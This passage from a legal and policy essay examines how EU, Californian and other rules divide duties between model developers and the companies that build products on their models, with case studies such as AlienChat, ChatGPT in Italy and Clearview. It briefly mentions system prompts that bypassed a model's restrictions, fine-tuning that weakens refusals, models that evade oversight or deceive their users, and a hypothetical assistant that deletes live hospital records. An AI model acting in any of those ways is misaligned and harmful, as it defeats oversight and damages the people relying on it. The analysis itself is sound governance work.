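Compute thresholds apply to each network separately. Two networks of 9×10^25 operations each stay below the American threshold of 10^26 even if a product always uses them together. EU law can apply to the combination, but only for sensitive uses. In draft guidelines from May 2026, the European Commission treats modules that jointly influence a high-risk decision as one AI system, so a provider cannot avoid the rules by splitting its product into modules that seem harmless separately. Nugteren points out that this does not help when agents belong to different companies and interact only in operation. Providers of high-risk systems must analyse how their products interact with others, but each has information only about its own side of the interaction. Even with full logs, the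 cause of a failure can be hard to find. In one study that Nugteren cites, the best AI system identified the agent responsible 53.5% of the time and the decisive step 14.2% of the time.

### Where duties for catastrophic risk should attach

These measurements can seem to undermine laws that regulate models. If scaffolding can move a score by 28 points and a larger budget can turn a two-hour horizon into a 14-hour one, the weights alone do not determine how dangerous a product is. The danger also depends on access. A network that can write attack code does little damage in a filtered chat window, but more with a command line, a large budget and a stolen password. On this view, the law should focus on deployments, because that is where someone decides what the network is allowed to access.

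But a scaffold can only draw out abilities that the weights support. McFadyen and colleagues gave old and new models the same scaffold and budgets. The newer models solved harder problems, and extra computing widened the gap between generations. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while most of the later ones kept improving. In the simulated network attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score well before its budget ran out.

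METR's result supports the same conclusion. If a simple loop does as well as a commercial product, anyone who obtains the weights can build the rest of the system. This strengthens the concern Howard raised about his own proposal, that rules for systems do not restrain people who download the weights to do harm. Scaffolds vary widely in quality, but that does not weaken the argument, because a determined attacker will look for a good one. The variation also means that a developer can easily underestimate its own model by testing it with a poor scaffold.

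For catastrophic risks, the main duty is better placed on the model, as long as the developer tests it with good scaffolding, realistic tools and large run-time computing budgets. OpenAI already does some of this. To test GPT-5 for dangerous capabilities, it trained versions that do not refuse and tried different prompts and scaffolds. It still describes the results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities.

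The argument does not apply to ordinary harms. Testing xAI's weights would not have revealed that an old instruction was about to return to the prompt. Nor will any duty on Company A stop Company B from giving its assistant the password to a live database. The companies that decide what goes in the prompt and what the assistant can access are the ones that can prevent the damage.

Even for catastrophic risks, a test before release goes out of date, because tokens get cheaper and outsiders write better scaffolds while the weights stay the same. AISI expects more people to be able to afford token budgets that are prohibitive today. If Company A tested its network at 2.5 million tokens and found a two-hour horizon, that result may be correct and still mislead a regulator two years later. In the EU, Company A has to keep assessing systemic risk for as long as the model is on the market. In California,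 its framework must explain how the company will revisit it, but cheaper computing alone does not require a new report.

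## Duties divided between the model maker and the product maker

Suppose a programmer at a hospital asks Company B's assistant to remove old test entries from the appointments database. Company A's network misinterprets the request and writes a command that also deletes live records. Company B's software runs it at once because Company B never set it to ask for confirmation. The hospital loses two days of appointments, and a patient who misses treatment suffers serious harm. Both companies contributed to that harm, because a better-trained network would have written a narrower command and a safer product would have stopped the broad one.

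### Testing, reporting and repair

Neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53 required anyone to test for this accident. The accident is far too small to count as a systemic risk under the EU AI Act or a catastrophic risk under SB 53, and selling the assistant to a hospital does not make it a high-risk system.

The duty to report is broader than the duty to test. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the provider of a model with systemic risk must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to certain kinds of harm, including serious harm to a person's health. The patient's injury fits this definition. The definition is not limited to incidents that involve systemic risk, although Company A could argue that the reporting duty is, because Article 55 concerns systemic risk.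 Company A therefore probably has to report the accident, even though it had no duty to test for it and does not run the product.

Company A may not learn of the accident, though. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report incidents, but Company B is not such a provider. Under the Code of Practice, Company A should look for incidents in news and police reports and make it easy for product makers and users to report them, but neither measure requires Company B to tell Company A about the accident.

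California requires a report of the accident only if it was a loss of control, a term SB 53 does not define. An assistant that misunderstood an instruction is not obviously out of control, but one that kept deleting after the programmer told it to stop probably is. If a report is required, Company A must again make it.

The quickest repair is a confirmation step, which Company B could add in an afternoon, though neither law requires it to. Company A could retrain its network to write more careful commands, but Company B holds its own fine-tuned copy of the weights, so the improved network would reach the hospital only if Company B adopted it and repeated the fine-tuning. Under SB 53, Company A must explain in its published framework how it responds to critical safety incidents, and the state can penalise it for departing from that framework, but the law does not prescribe any particular repair.

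SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act as introduced place no frontier duties on a company like B, no matter how much its choices affect the outcome. That is defensible for laws about catastrophes, because the hospital can still sue Company B for negligence or breach of contract. But a lawsuit comes after the injury, and the hospital would have to show whose mistake caused it, probably using logs that Company B keeps.

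### What Company A must tell Company B

Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to inform companies that intend to build it into their systems. The provider must do so without waiting for a request and must keep the documents up to date. According to the European Commission, they cover:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the provider's policy on acceptable use;
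- the architecture, the number of parameters, and the form of inputs and outputs;
- instructions for integration, including the infrastructure and tools it needs;
- the type and origin of the data used for training, testing and validation, and how the provider selected them.

This list does not include the results of Company A's safety tests. But the documents must enable product makers to understand the model's limitations as well as its capabilities, so Company A could hardly leave out a known tendency to delete more than the user asked. Company A can withhold trade secrets. If the AI Office asks, Company A must also give it a fuller file covering the training process, the computing resources and the energy used, which Company B has no right to see.

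A warning would have given Company B good reason to add the confirmation step. The Act still would not have required the step, because the information duty helps product makers comply with their own duties, and Company B has few. SB 53 has no equivalent duty, so Company B can read the transparency report that Company A publishes but must negotiate for anything more.

Sun and colleagues see no harm in companies dividing responsibilities by contract, as long as an identifiable company bears each one. That works for two firms of similar size, but a start-up that accepts a large developer's standard terms will probably get whatever division the developer prefers.

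### How a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system

Company B would have much heavier duties if its assistant were a high-risk system. If it built the system itself, it would be the provider under the Act's ordinary definition. Under Article 25, a company that starts from someone else's finished system becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

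Suppose Company B had licensed Company A's finished chat product instead of the bare network, and turned it into a tool for ranking job applicants. Annex III lists recruitment as a sensitive use, so Company B would become the provider of a high-risk system without retraining anything. Company A would no longer be the provider of that system, though it would keep its duties for the model. A customer can also become the provider of a high-risk system, as a bank would if it started using Company B's coding assistant to decide which programmers to promote.

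The original provider must then give the new provider the information, technical access and other help it reasonably needs. The original provider does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Company A can therefore avoid having to help by adding one sentence to its terms. A company that ignores that sentence has all the duties of a high-risk provider and cannot claim help under this rule.

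Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and a company that supplies a component of it to set out in a written agreement what information and technical access the provider will get. This could give Company B more information and access than Article 53 does, since the agreement has to cover what Company B needs for its own compliance.

| | Company A in the EU | Company B in the EU, ordinary assistant | Provider of a high-risk system in the EU | Company A under SB 53 |
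|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | For systemic risks | No duty | For risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | For catastrophic risks |
| Report | Serious incidents, to the AI Office | No duty | Serious incidents, to a national authority | Critical safety incidents, to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Repair | Reduce systemic risks | No duty | Correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules | Follow its own published framework |

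The duties in the fourth column begin in December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III.

### Published weights

A developer that publishes its model's weights may have no contract with the companies that build on them, and EU law also relaxes its duty to inform those companies. According to the European Commission, the provider of an open-source model need not prepare the documents for product makers. To qualify, the provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model for free. Company A does not qualify because its model has systemic risk.

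With a smaller open model, Company B might get only the public summary of training content. If it built the applicant-ranking tool on that model, it would have to show that the training data met the Act's quality criteria, even though nobody had to tell it much about that data. Article 25(4) helps in principle, because it requires a written agreement and its exception for free and open-source components does not extend to general-purpose models. But it is hard to see how a developer would conclude such agreements with thousands of strangers.

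The larger problem is that the downloaded weights don't include the safeguards Company A can apply when it runs the network on its own servers: filtering requests and answers, watching accounts for signs of misuse and cutting off a customer. Sun and colleagues classify such filters as parts of a system even when the developer sells the whole bundle as a "model", and add that bundling does not release the developer from its duties for the model inside. The weights do include refusals that Company A trained into the network, though a little fine-tuning can weaken them. Company A could publish its filter as well, but whoever downloads the weights can leave it out.

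Monitoring also helps with accidents. A developer that hosts the network for many products might notice a run of destructive commands and correct the network for all of them within days. Once the developer has published the network, it can't see those commands, and its correction reaches only the people who download the new version.

In the EU, Company A must still assess and reduce the systemic risks of a model that it publishes, so its assessment should leave out safeguards that downloaders will not have. In California, publishing the weights counts as deployment, so Company A must issue its transparency report. After publication, neither law requires anyone downstream to replace the filters and monitoring, unless the product is high-risk in the EU or some other rule for systems applies.

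Publication lets Company B test the network without asking permission, keep a version that works, and build its own safeguards. The European Commission defends the exemptions on the ground that open models support research and innovation and are transparent by nature. This argument is fair where the product maker wants to avoid accidents, but it does not address Howard's concern about people who download weights to do harm.

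### Models that stay inside the company

Company A might never sell its network and use it only for its own work. Recital 97 brings a provider's own marketed products under the model rules, but makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could use a modest model to summarise its meetings without taking on the duties for models. If it used the same model to screen job applicants in Dublin, the European Commission would treat the model as placed on the market.

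Under the recital, however, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, so Company A apparently cannot rely on the exception. But a recital cannot create a duty that the articles do not contain. Articles 53 and 55 apply to providers, which Article 3(3) defines as companies that place a model on the market, and the Commission describes the duties in the same way. The Act's exemption for models still in research or development also suggests that the duties apply only once a model is placed on the market.

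Suppose Company A's researchers in California use the unreleased network to design its successor. Company A has a strong argument, based on the wording of the articles, that it has no obligations under EU law yet. The Commission could reply that the work is essential for a product that Company A sells in Europe, or that the recital shows what legislators intended. If Company A later markets the network in the EU, the Commission's lifecycle rule covers it from the start of pre-training.

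SB 53, California's law, applies whether or not the developer sells its model. A large frontier developer's published framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. New York's amended RAISE Act contains a similar requirement. The public learns less than the state does, because a transparency report is due only when the developer deploys a model, and California exempts the summaries from its public records law. Neither state requires the developer to wait for a response before it continues using the model.

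The AI Act is stricter about systems used in-house. A company puts a system into service when it first uses the system itself. If Company B built the tool for scoring programmers and used it only on its own staff, it would still be the provider of a high-risk system. California's SB 53 has no such rule, and its duties on internal use apply only to large frontier developers.

### AlienChat: prompts as evidence of control

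The best-known disputes about models and products arose under laws other than the AI Act and SB 53. The AlienChat case in Shanghai, for example, was prosecuted under criminal obscenity law. The app offered AI companions and ran on language models from abroad, which its makers had connected without the required security assessment or registration, according to Yicai's *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*. It had about 116,000 registered users, including 24,000 who paid. Investigators sampled 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and classified 3,618 (29%) as obscene. The obscene chats came from 141 of the 150 users.

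The trial court convicted the app's main developer and its operator in 2025. It found that their system prompts had bypassed the language model's moral restrictions, that the app's output was highly controllable and predictable, and that the defendants had substantial control over it, as etnet's *【ＡＩ】內地首宗AI陪聊App涉黃案二審未宣判，開發者及營運者一審判囚4年及1年6個月* (2026) reports. The defendants had also promoted the app by ranking popular characters and rewarding the users who created them.

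The defence replied that the prompts were meant to make the characters livelier and more human, and that the obscene text arose from the interaction between user and AI. On appeal, the effect of the prompts became a central issue. One defence lawyer asked the court to allow an experiment on whether and how the prompts affected the output, according to 网易's *大量用户跟AI聊天内容“涉黄”，App开发者、运营者被判刑* (2026), a Southern Metropolis Daily report. The obvious experiment would send the same messages to the same model with and without AlienChat's prompts. If the model wrote the same material either way, the prompts would explain little. In May 2026 the court heard an expert it had chosen on technical questions, including whether large models have evident defects.

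On December 3, 2026, the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court upheld the sentences of four years and eighteen months. It changed the offence from producing obscene material for profit to producing and disseminating it, according to 刘 (2026) in the Beijing News report *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*. The trial court had accepted that private chats between a user and an AI were not dissemination in the typical sense. The first press reports got the new verdict from the defendants' families and lawyers and did not include the court's reasons. The addition of "disseminating" may mean that the judges gave more importance to supplying the text to users. If so, it would matter less whether the prompts or the model's weights had produced the text.

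The courts decided that people who build a product on another company's model can be criminally responsible for what it writes. They did not decide whether the model's makers shared the blame, since only the developer and the operator were on trial. The case is also a poor guide to accidents like the hospital's. The trial court thought AlienChat's makers had designed the app to produce obscene text, whereas Company B never wanted its assistant to delete anything it shouldn't.

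Guidance from China's Supreme People's Court fits the hospital case more closely. In its opinions of September 7, 2026, the court applies ordinary fault liability to most AI disputes and tells judges to divide responsibility among developers, providers and users. According to Chang Tsi & Partners' *China's First Judicial Rules On AI Disputes* (2026), judges should consider the type of service, the source of the training data, and each party's involvement, precautions and earnings. Under this approach, a judge could hold both Company A and Company B partly responsible without first deciding where the model ends and the system begins.

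### ChatGPT in Italy: conditions for the service

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), used the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to temporarily restrict OpenAI's processing of the data of people in Italy. Twelve days later, it agreed to suspend the restriction if nine conditions were met. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) lists them.

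None of the conditions required OpenAI to retrain or delete GPT-3.5, the model behind the free service. They covered notices, the legal basis for training on users' chats, ways to object to the use of personal data in training, an age check and a public information campaign. The condition most closely related to the trained model required OpenAI to let people correct inaccurate personal data in ChatGPT's output or, if that was technically impossible, have the data deleted. OpenAI answered that it was still researching correction and offered a form and an email address for requests. ChatGPT returned to Italy with the same trained model.

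If Company B had been running such a service on Company A's network, it could have met some of the conditions alone, such as adding a link to the privacy notice, checking users' ages and planning a stricter age check. It would have needed Company A's help to give people a way to object to Company A's use of their data in training, and to explain that training.

The authority imposed the €15 million fine in November 2024, partly over the legal basis for training, and also ordered a six-month information campaign. Its decision named ChatGPT as the service and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as the models underlying it, so the authority was aware of the distinction.

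On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) upheld OpenAI's challenge and overturned the fine because the Garante no longer had the power to decide the case. Under the GDPR, one lead authority handles a company's cross-border processing, normally the authority in the country where the company has its main EU establishment. Ireland's authority had formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that establishment on 15 February 2024, while the Italian proceedings were still open. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches completed before that date, and had sent Ireland its files on the continuing ones. The court found no legal basis for treating the two kinds of breach separately and held that the whole case should have moved to Ireland.

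The court never decided whether OpenAI had a lawful basis for training on personal data, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* points out. It also didn't consider whether a remedy for unlawful training must change the model's weights. Its reasoning on regulators' powers could matter where two companies are involved. If Company A had its main EU establishment in Ireland and Company B had one in Germany, different lead authorities might handle the training and the service, and neither could on its own settle a complaint about both.

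### Clearview AI: the database and the algorithm

In 2022, Clearview AI settled a lawsuit that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had brought in Illinois, where a law restricts the collection of biometric data. The settlement left Clearview free to sell its algorithm outside Illinois but barred it from giving most private companies anywhere in the United States access to its database of faceprints. It also barred Clearview from giving anyone in Illinois access for five years. Clearview admitted no liability, according to Sun and colleagues.

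The database is part of the system because the product looks up data in it when someone submits a photograph, much as Company B's product does with its store of documents. The algorithm is a trained model. Clearview had trained it on photographs scraped from the web, and restricting the database did not undo whatever the model had learned from them. Sun and colleagues would treat training data as part of the model's scope, because the data shape its parameters.

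The settlement was an agreement between two parties, so it did not establish that a model is lawful when its training data were not. The court did not have to decide whether Illinois law applied to the algorithm, and a later claimant could still argue that it does.

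## Proposals for drawing the line

The Clearview settlement distinguished a trained algorithm from a database, but the parties did not need a general rule for distinguishing a model from the rest of a product. Sun and colleagues propose one for products built on neural networks. They define the model as the trained parameters and their architecture, and the system as the model plus an interface, configuration and any other components.

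### The component test

Sun and colleagues drew three criteria from the OECD's 2024 memorandum. A part belongs to the model if the system needs it to make inferences, it consists of parameters that change during training, and those parameters usually stay fixed after deployment. They then shortened the test, so that a part belongs to the model if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters. The shorter version works better for a network that keeps learning after release, because it does not require the parameters to stay fixed.

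Strictly applied, the test would exclude the architecture, which contains no trained parameters, but Sun and colleagues include it because the weights are useless without it.

The table applies the test to the parts of Company B's assistant. It also covers the router of a mixture-of-experts network, a small trained component that sends each token to a few of the network's many sub-networks, called "experts".

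| Part | Component of the system? | Trained parameters? | Part of a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System prompt | Arguably | No | No |
| Retrieval store | Yes, if built into the product | No | No |
| Temperature setting | No, a setting | No | No |
| Fine-tuning adapter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Output filter, list of patterns | Yes | No | No |
| Output filter, neural network | Yes | Yes | Yes, but a separate one |
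| Mixture-of-experts router | Yes | Yes | Yes, together with the experts |

The system prompt is qualified with "arguably" because Sun and colleagues allow in their text that a prompt stored with the product can be a component, but treat it as an input in their tables. The result is the same either way, because a prompt contains no trained parameters.

Most of these answers match how engineers talk, and an official could work them out from a list of parts. The test also settles a question that the AI Act leaves open, by making Company B's LoRA adapter part of the model.

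### Filters, tools and bundles

Company B's malware filter is a harder case. If it is a neural network, it passes both parts of the test, and Sun and colleagues accept that some filters are part of a model. Elsewhere, they class output filters as part of the system, not the model. Their grouping rule reconciles the two statements by treating several trained parts as one model if they work together on a single inference and cannot perform it separately. Company B's filter can judge a piece of code without Company A's network, so it is a second model inside the same system.

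Under the grouping rule, a mixture-of-experts router and its experts form one model because their designers never meant them to work separately. The router in GPT-5 chose between models that could each answer without it, so the product contained several models.

The rule works less well for some safeguards. Suppose Company A uses a filter on finished text, then replaces that filter with a small trained classifier that reads the network's activations. The classifier is useless without the network, so it arguably belongs to the model. The safeguard would then have moved from the system into the model, though its purpose had not changed.

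An agent's tools usually contain no trained parameters, so they are not part of a model. Sun and colleagues leave open whether the tools are part of the system. A function that Company B wrote to edit files looks like a component, while the hospital's appointments database looks more like part of the environment. A commercial search service that Company B pays for but does not control could be either. If a law required Company B to test its system, the answer would determine whether the company had to test what the tools do or only the requests the system sends them. Sun and colleagues raise the same doubt about retrieved documents, although their test counts a built-in document store as a component.

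Company A might also sell its network, a default system prompt and a moderation filter together as a "model". Sun and colleagues treat the bundle as mere packaging, so Company A keeps its duties for the network inside. But if Company A offers the bundle through an API, the product also has an interface, which on a natural reading makes it a system. The maker of nearly every hosted model would then also be providing a system, and would have the duties of both a model provider and a system provider.

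OpenAI and Anthropic's change from "model card" to "system card" is some evidence that usage is moving towards this distinction. Sun and colleagues link the change to products that had come to include more than a model, which matters to their argument because they want legal terms to follow technical usage. But usage is not settled. Google DeepMind kept the older title, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports separate tests of individual models.

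Sun and colleagues concede that others may find their boundaries arbitrary. They limit their working definition to neural networks and expect it to last at least five to ten years. The definition does not settle when a changed model becomes a new one. For example, a developer might keep the weights but replace the activation function, the simple formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input, and the definition does not determine whether the result is a new model.

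The European Commission's lifecycle rule and one-third criterion deal with such changes over time, while the component test deals with what a model consists of. The Commission could therefore add the test to its guidelines without dropping its own rules, and Sun and colleagues recommend doing so because it needs no amendment to the Act. Regulators in New York would have more trouble adopting it because their statute defines a model as a machine-based system.

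### Letting the provider declare the boundary

Ze Shen Chin and Koen Holtman propose that the provider of a new model state in advance, in its documentation, exactly what it considers to be the model's boundaries. Sun and colleagues support the idea, but their support is not independent because Chin is one of them.

Company A knows its own design better than any legislator, and a declaration made before an accident would make it harder to redraw the boundary afterwards. Company B would also benefit, because it could check before signing the licence whether Company A's description of the model included the default prompt and the filter, or only the weights.

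The weakness is that Company A would choose a boundary that suited it. If it left out a router that strongly affects safety and a competitor with the same design included one, a regulator could not easily compare the two. Company B might also assume that Company A had taken responsibility for a part that Company A had left out.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe an arrangement that would reduce the first problem. A developer could divide its products into models and systems however it liked, but it would have to publish, and keep up to date, a specification of intended behaviour covering each one it offered to the public. Company A would then gain little by moving a router out of one document, because it would have to describe the router's effects in another. This works only within one company's products, so it would not help with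 the adapter or the tools that Company B adds.

### Adding named features to the scope

Sun and colleagues prefer to define "model" narrowly and have legislators name anything else they want to cover. For example, if legislators want a law to include recommendation systems that have no identifiable model, they should add a separate provision instead of broadening the definition of "model". Where no technical term fits, Sun and colleagues would rather coin a new one.

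EU law already takes some factors outside a model's weights into account. The Code of Practice lists safeguards outside the weights, and Annex XIII lists tools and autonomy. According to Nannini and colleagues, the AI Office has confirmed that tools and autonomy can be decisive in a finding of systemic risk.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI at run time, lists four ways that Pistillo and Villalobos identified to reach frontier capabilities without crossing a training-compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of computing at run time. The first three still produce trained parameters with an architecture, so a narrow definition of a model covers the results even though the threshold misses them. Extra computing at run time leaves the model unchanged, so a legislature that wants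 to regulate it has to name it in the law.

Explicit additions show companies and courts what the legislature meant to cover. They also avoid giving "model" a legal meaning that differs from the one engineers use. But a list contains only what its drafters thought of, and naming a feature does not establish who is responsible for it. Annex XIII, for example, does not specify whose tools count.

### Regulating only the deployed system

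Howard proposed applying SB 1047's definition to systems. A law that applied only to systems would remove most of the boundary problem. The weights, adapter, prompt and filter would all be parts of the product Company B sells, and Company B would have to make sure they worked safely together. The only boundary left to define would be the one between the system and its tools and data.

Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) make a more moderate proposal in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe. They see value in giving one company, such as the system's provider, primary responsibility before a product reaches the market, so that companies do not repeat each other's compliance work. Once it is on the market, every company involved would have to share the information that others need to deal with incidents. Company B would then have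 to tell Company A about the hospital's deleted records, which the AI Act does not currently require.

Meyers and colleagues also argue that agents fit neither the high-risk category nor the one for general-purpose models, because much of the risk depends on how a company deploys them. Amazon, Microsoft and TCS, which all sell AI services, were among the members that gave the project support or input. Their involvement is a reason for some care with the proposal to put more of the initial responsibility on system providers. However, these companies often provide systems themselves.

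Howard conceded that rules for systems would not stop someone who uses a model to do harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous tendencies, such as deception, may form during training. A company that buys the model can seldom detect or correct them, and the model may deceive the company itself. If a thousand companies built products on one developer's model, each would have to look for the same fault, and none could repair it as well as the developer.

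Rules for deployment can also cover too many companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect access to jobs or to services such as loans. They argue that an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Their example employer is a small business, which the bill would have exempted, but the argument holds for larger employers.

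The bill's very broad definition of a decision caused the problem, and a law on systems could use a narrower one. The EU's list of high-risk uses is much narrower, though it omits Company B's assistant.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would place legal duties on large AI developers rather than on particular models or uses. They made the proposal in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, before Ball joined the White House's science and technology office. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

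Such a company might have to report regularly whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or deploying. It would also report any major decision likely to greatly increase capability or substantially increase the risk of severe harm, whether the decision was to release a new model, change an old one or put an existing model into a new system.

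One reason for the proposal is that training compute is becoming harder to define. If a developer has to restart a failed run from an earlier checkpoint, a law must specify whether the repeated work counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider a model that helps to discover a more efficient architecture. If Company A's network did this, the company might train an equally capable successor with 5×10^25 operations. California would not class the successor as a frontier model, but the proposal would still cover Company A because of its spending.

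Other risks do not come from a single model. A spy might steal an unpublished training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with two models, a highly capable agent without dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model with it. The combination could be much more dangerous than either model alone, and a law based on assessing each model separately could fail to cover that danger.

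They compare AI developers to banks, whose conduct can make a safe product risky overnight, and contrast them with drug makers, whose products usually stay the same after they leave the factory. The comparison suits a company that runs its model on its own servers and can change it every week. It suits published weights less well, because the developer's later conduct doesn't affect copies that other people hold.

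The paper seems to have drawn no direct published reply, but Ball and Ramakrishnan raise two objections themselves. The first is that a developer might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. They answer that courts already deal with such tricks in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that the few companies at the frontier would find it hard to hide. The second is that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers who spend much less. They concede that company-based rules would not be enough in that case, and that they have no very good solution for models behind the frontier.

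Their proposal still uses the word "model", since its sample wording defines the relevant research as work to develop or train "advanced artificial intelligence models". The exact boundary of the model matters less, because a company that spends billions on training will qualify whether or not its filter counts as part of the model. But a company near the spending threshold could still dispute which spending counts.

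The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, would keep a category of frontier models but base it on capabilities, because models with identical capabilities may otherwise face different rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) takes a similar approach but includes systems, defining frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a trigger based on dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to look for them. This problem is serious for tests of deception or help with weapons, but less so for general benchmarks, because developers have a commercial reason to publish good results.

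In the United States, SB 53 already combines model-based and company-based triggers by reserving many of its duties for frontier developers with large revenues. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such a mixed design a sensible intermediate step, as long as the duties cover the company's risky activities as a whole.

The choice between revenue and research spending as the basis for a threshold matters for companies that sell little. a16z's *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue Based Thresholds* argues for revenue thresholds to help start-ups, in which the firm invests. But if Company A used its network only for its own research and sold almost nothing, it could fall below California's revenue threshold and avoid the duties on internal use, while a threshold based on research spending would cover it.

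A 2026 article in Lawfare goes further and describes a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. Developers could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics expect such a body to be captured by the industry or to stifle it, and the article proposes to guard against both through the body's governance and its relationship with the agency. Legislators would still have to define "frontier developer" to decide who must join.

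### The proposals and the running example

The proposals differ in how they treat three facts from the running example. Company B fine-tunes the network with 10^22 operations and later rewrites the assistant's system prompt. Company A uses an unreleased network to design its successor.

| Proposal | Company B's fine-tuning | New system prompt | Company A's internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component test alone | Changes the model; duties depend on other rules | Changes only the system | The network is a model; duties depend on other rules |
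| Declared boundaries | Outside Company A's declaration | Outside Company A's declaration | No declaration before release, unless the law requires one |
| Narrow definition with named additions | Covered if the law names small modifications | Covered if the law names prompts | Covered if the law names internal use |
| Deployed system only | Company B tests the finished assistant | Company B checks the assistant again | Covered only if the law includes systems built for in-house use |
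| Company | Company B spends too little | Company B spends too little | Covered |

Named additions can handle all three facts, but only because a legislature can always add a problem it knows about to the list. SB 53's rules on internal use show that this can work, but the approach does not help with techniques that nobody has foreseen.

Rules for systems handle Company B's case best. They would fill the gap that the EU's one-third criterion leaves, because somebody would have to test the fine-tuned assistant, however little computing the fine-tuning took. They would also cover a prompt change like the one at xAI. A sensible law would exempt trivial edits, so a company would still have to judge whether a change was substantial, but it could at least test the whole product.

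Rules for companies deal best with Company A, whose internal use may create risks long before it has a customer. They could also cover changes to the prompts of a large developer's own chatbot, if regulators required procedures for approving such changes. They would not cover Company B, no matter how it modified the network.

Combining the two therefore makes more sense than choosing between them. Large developers would have duties for catastrophic risks, and product makers would have lighter duties for ordinary accidents. A small fine-tune that raised a catastrophic risk would still be a difficult case. Company B would be responsible for testing the assistant, but it might lack the staff and secret information needed to test for risks such as help with biological weapons. Company A has the expertise, but it would have to learn of the fine-tuning and get access to the fine-tuned model.

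The component test would still be useful under such a combination because the two companies have to exchange information. If Company A tells Company B that its network refuses 99% of requests for malware, Company B needs to know whether Company A tested the weights alone or with a filter that stayed on Company A's servers.
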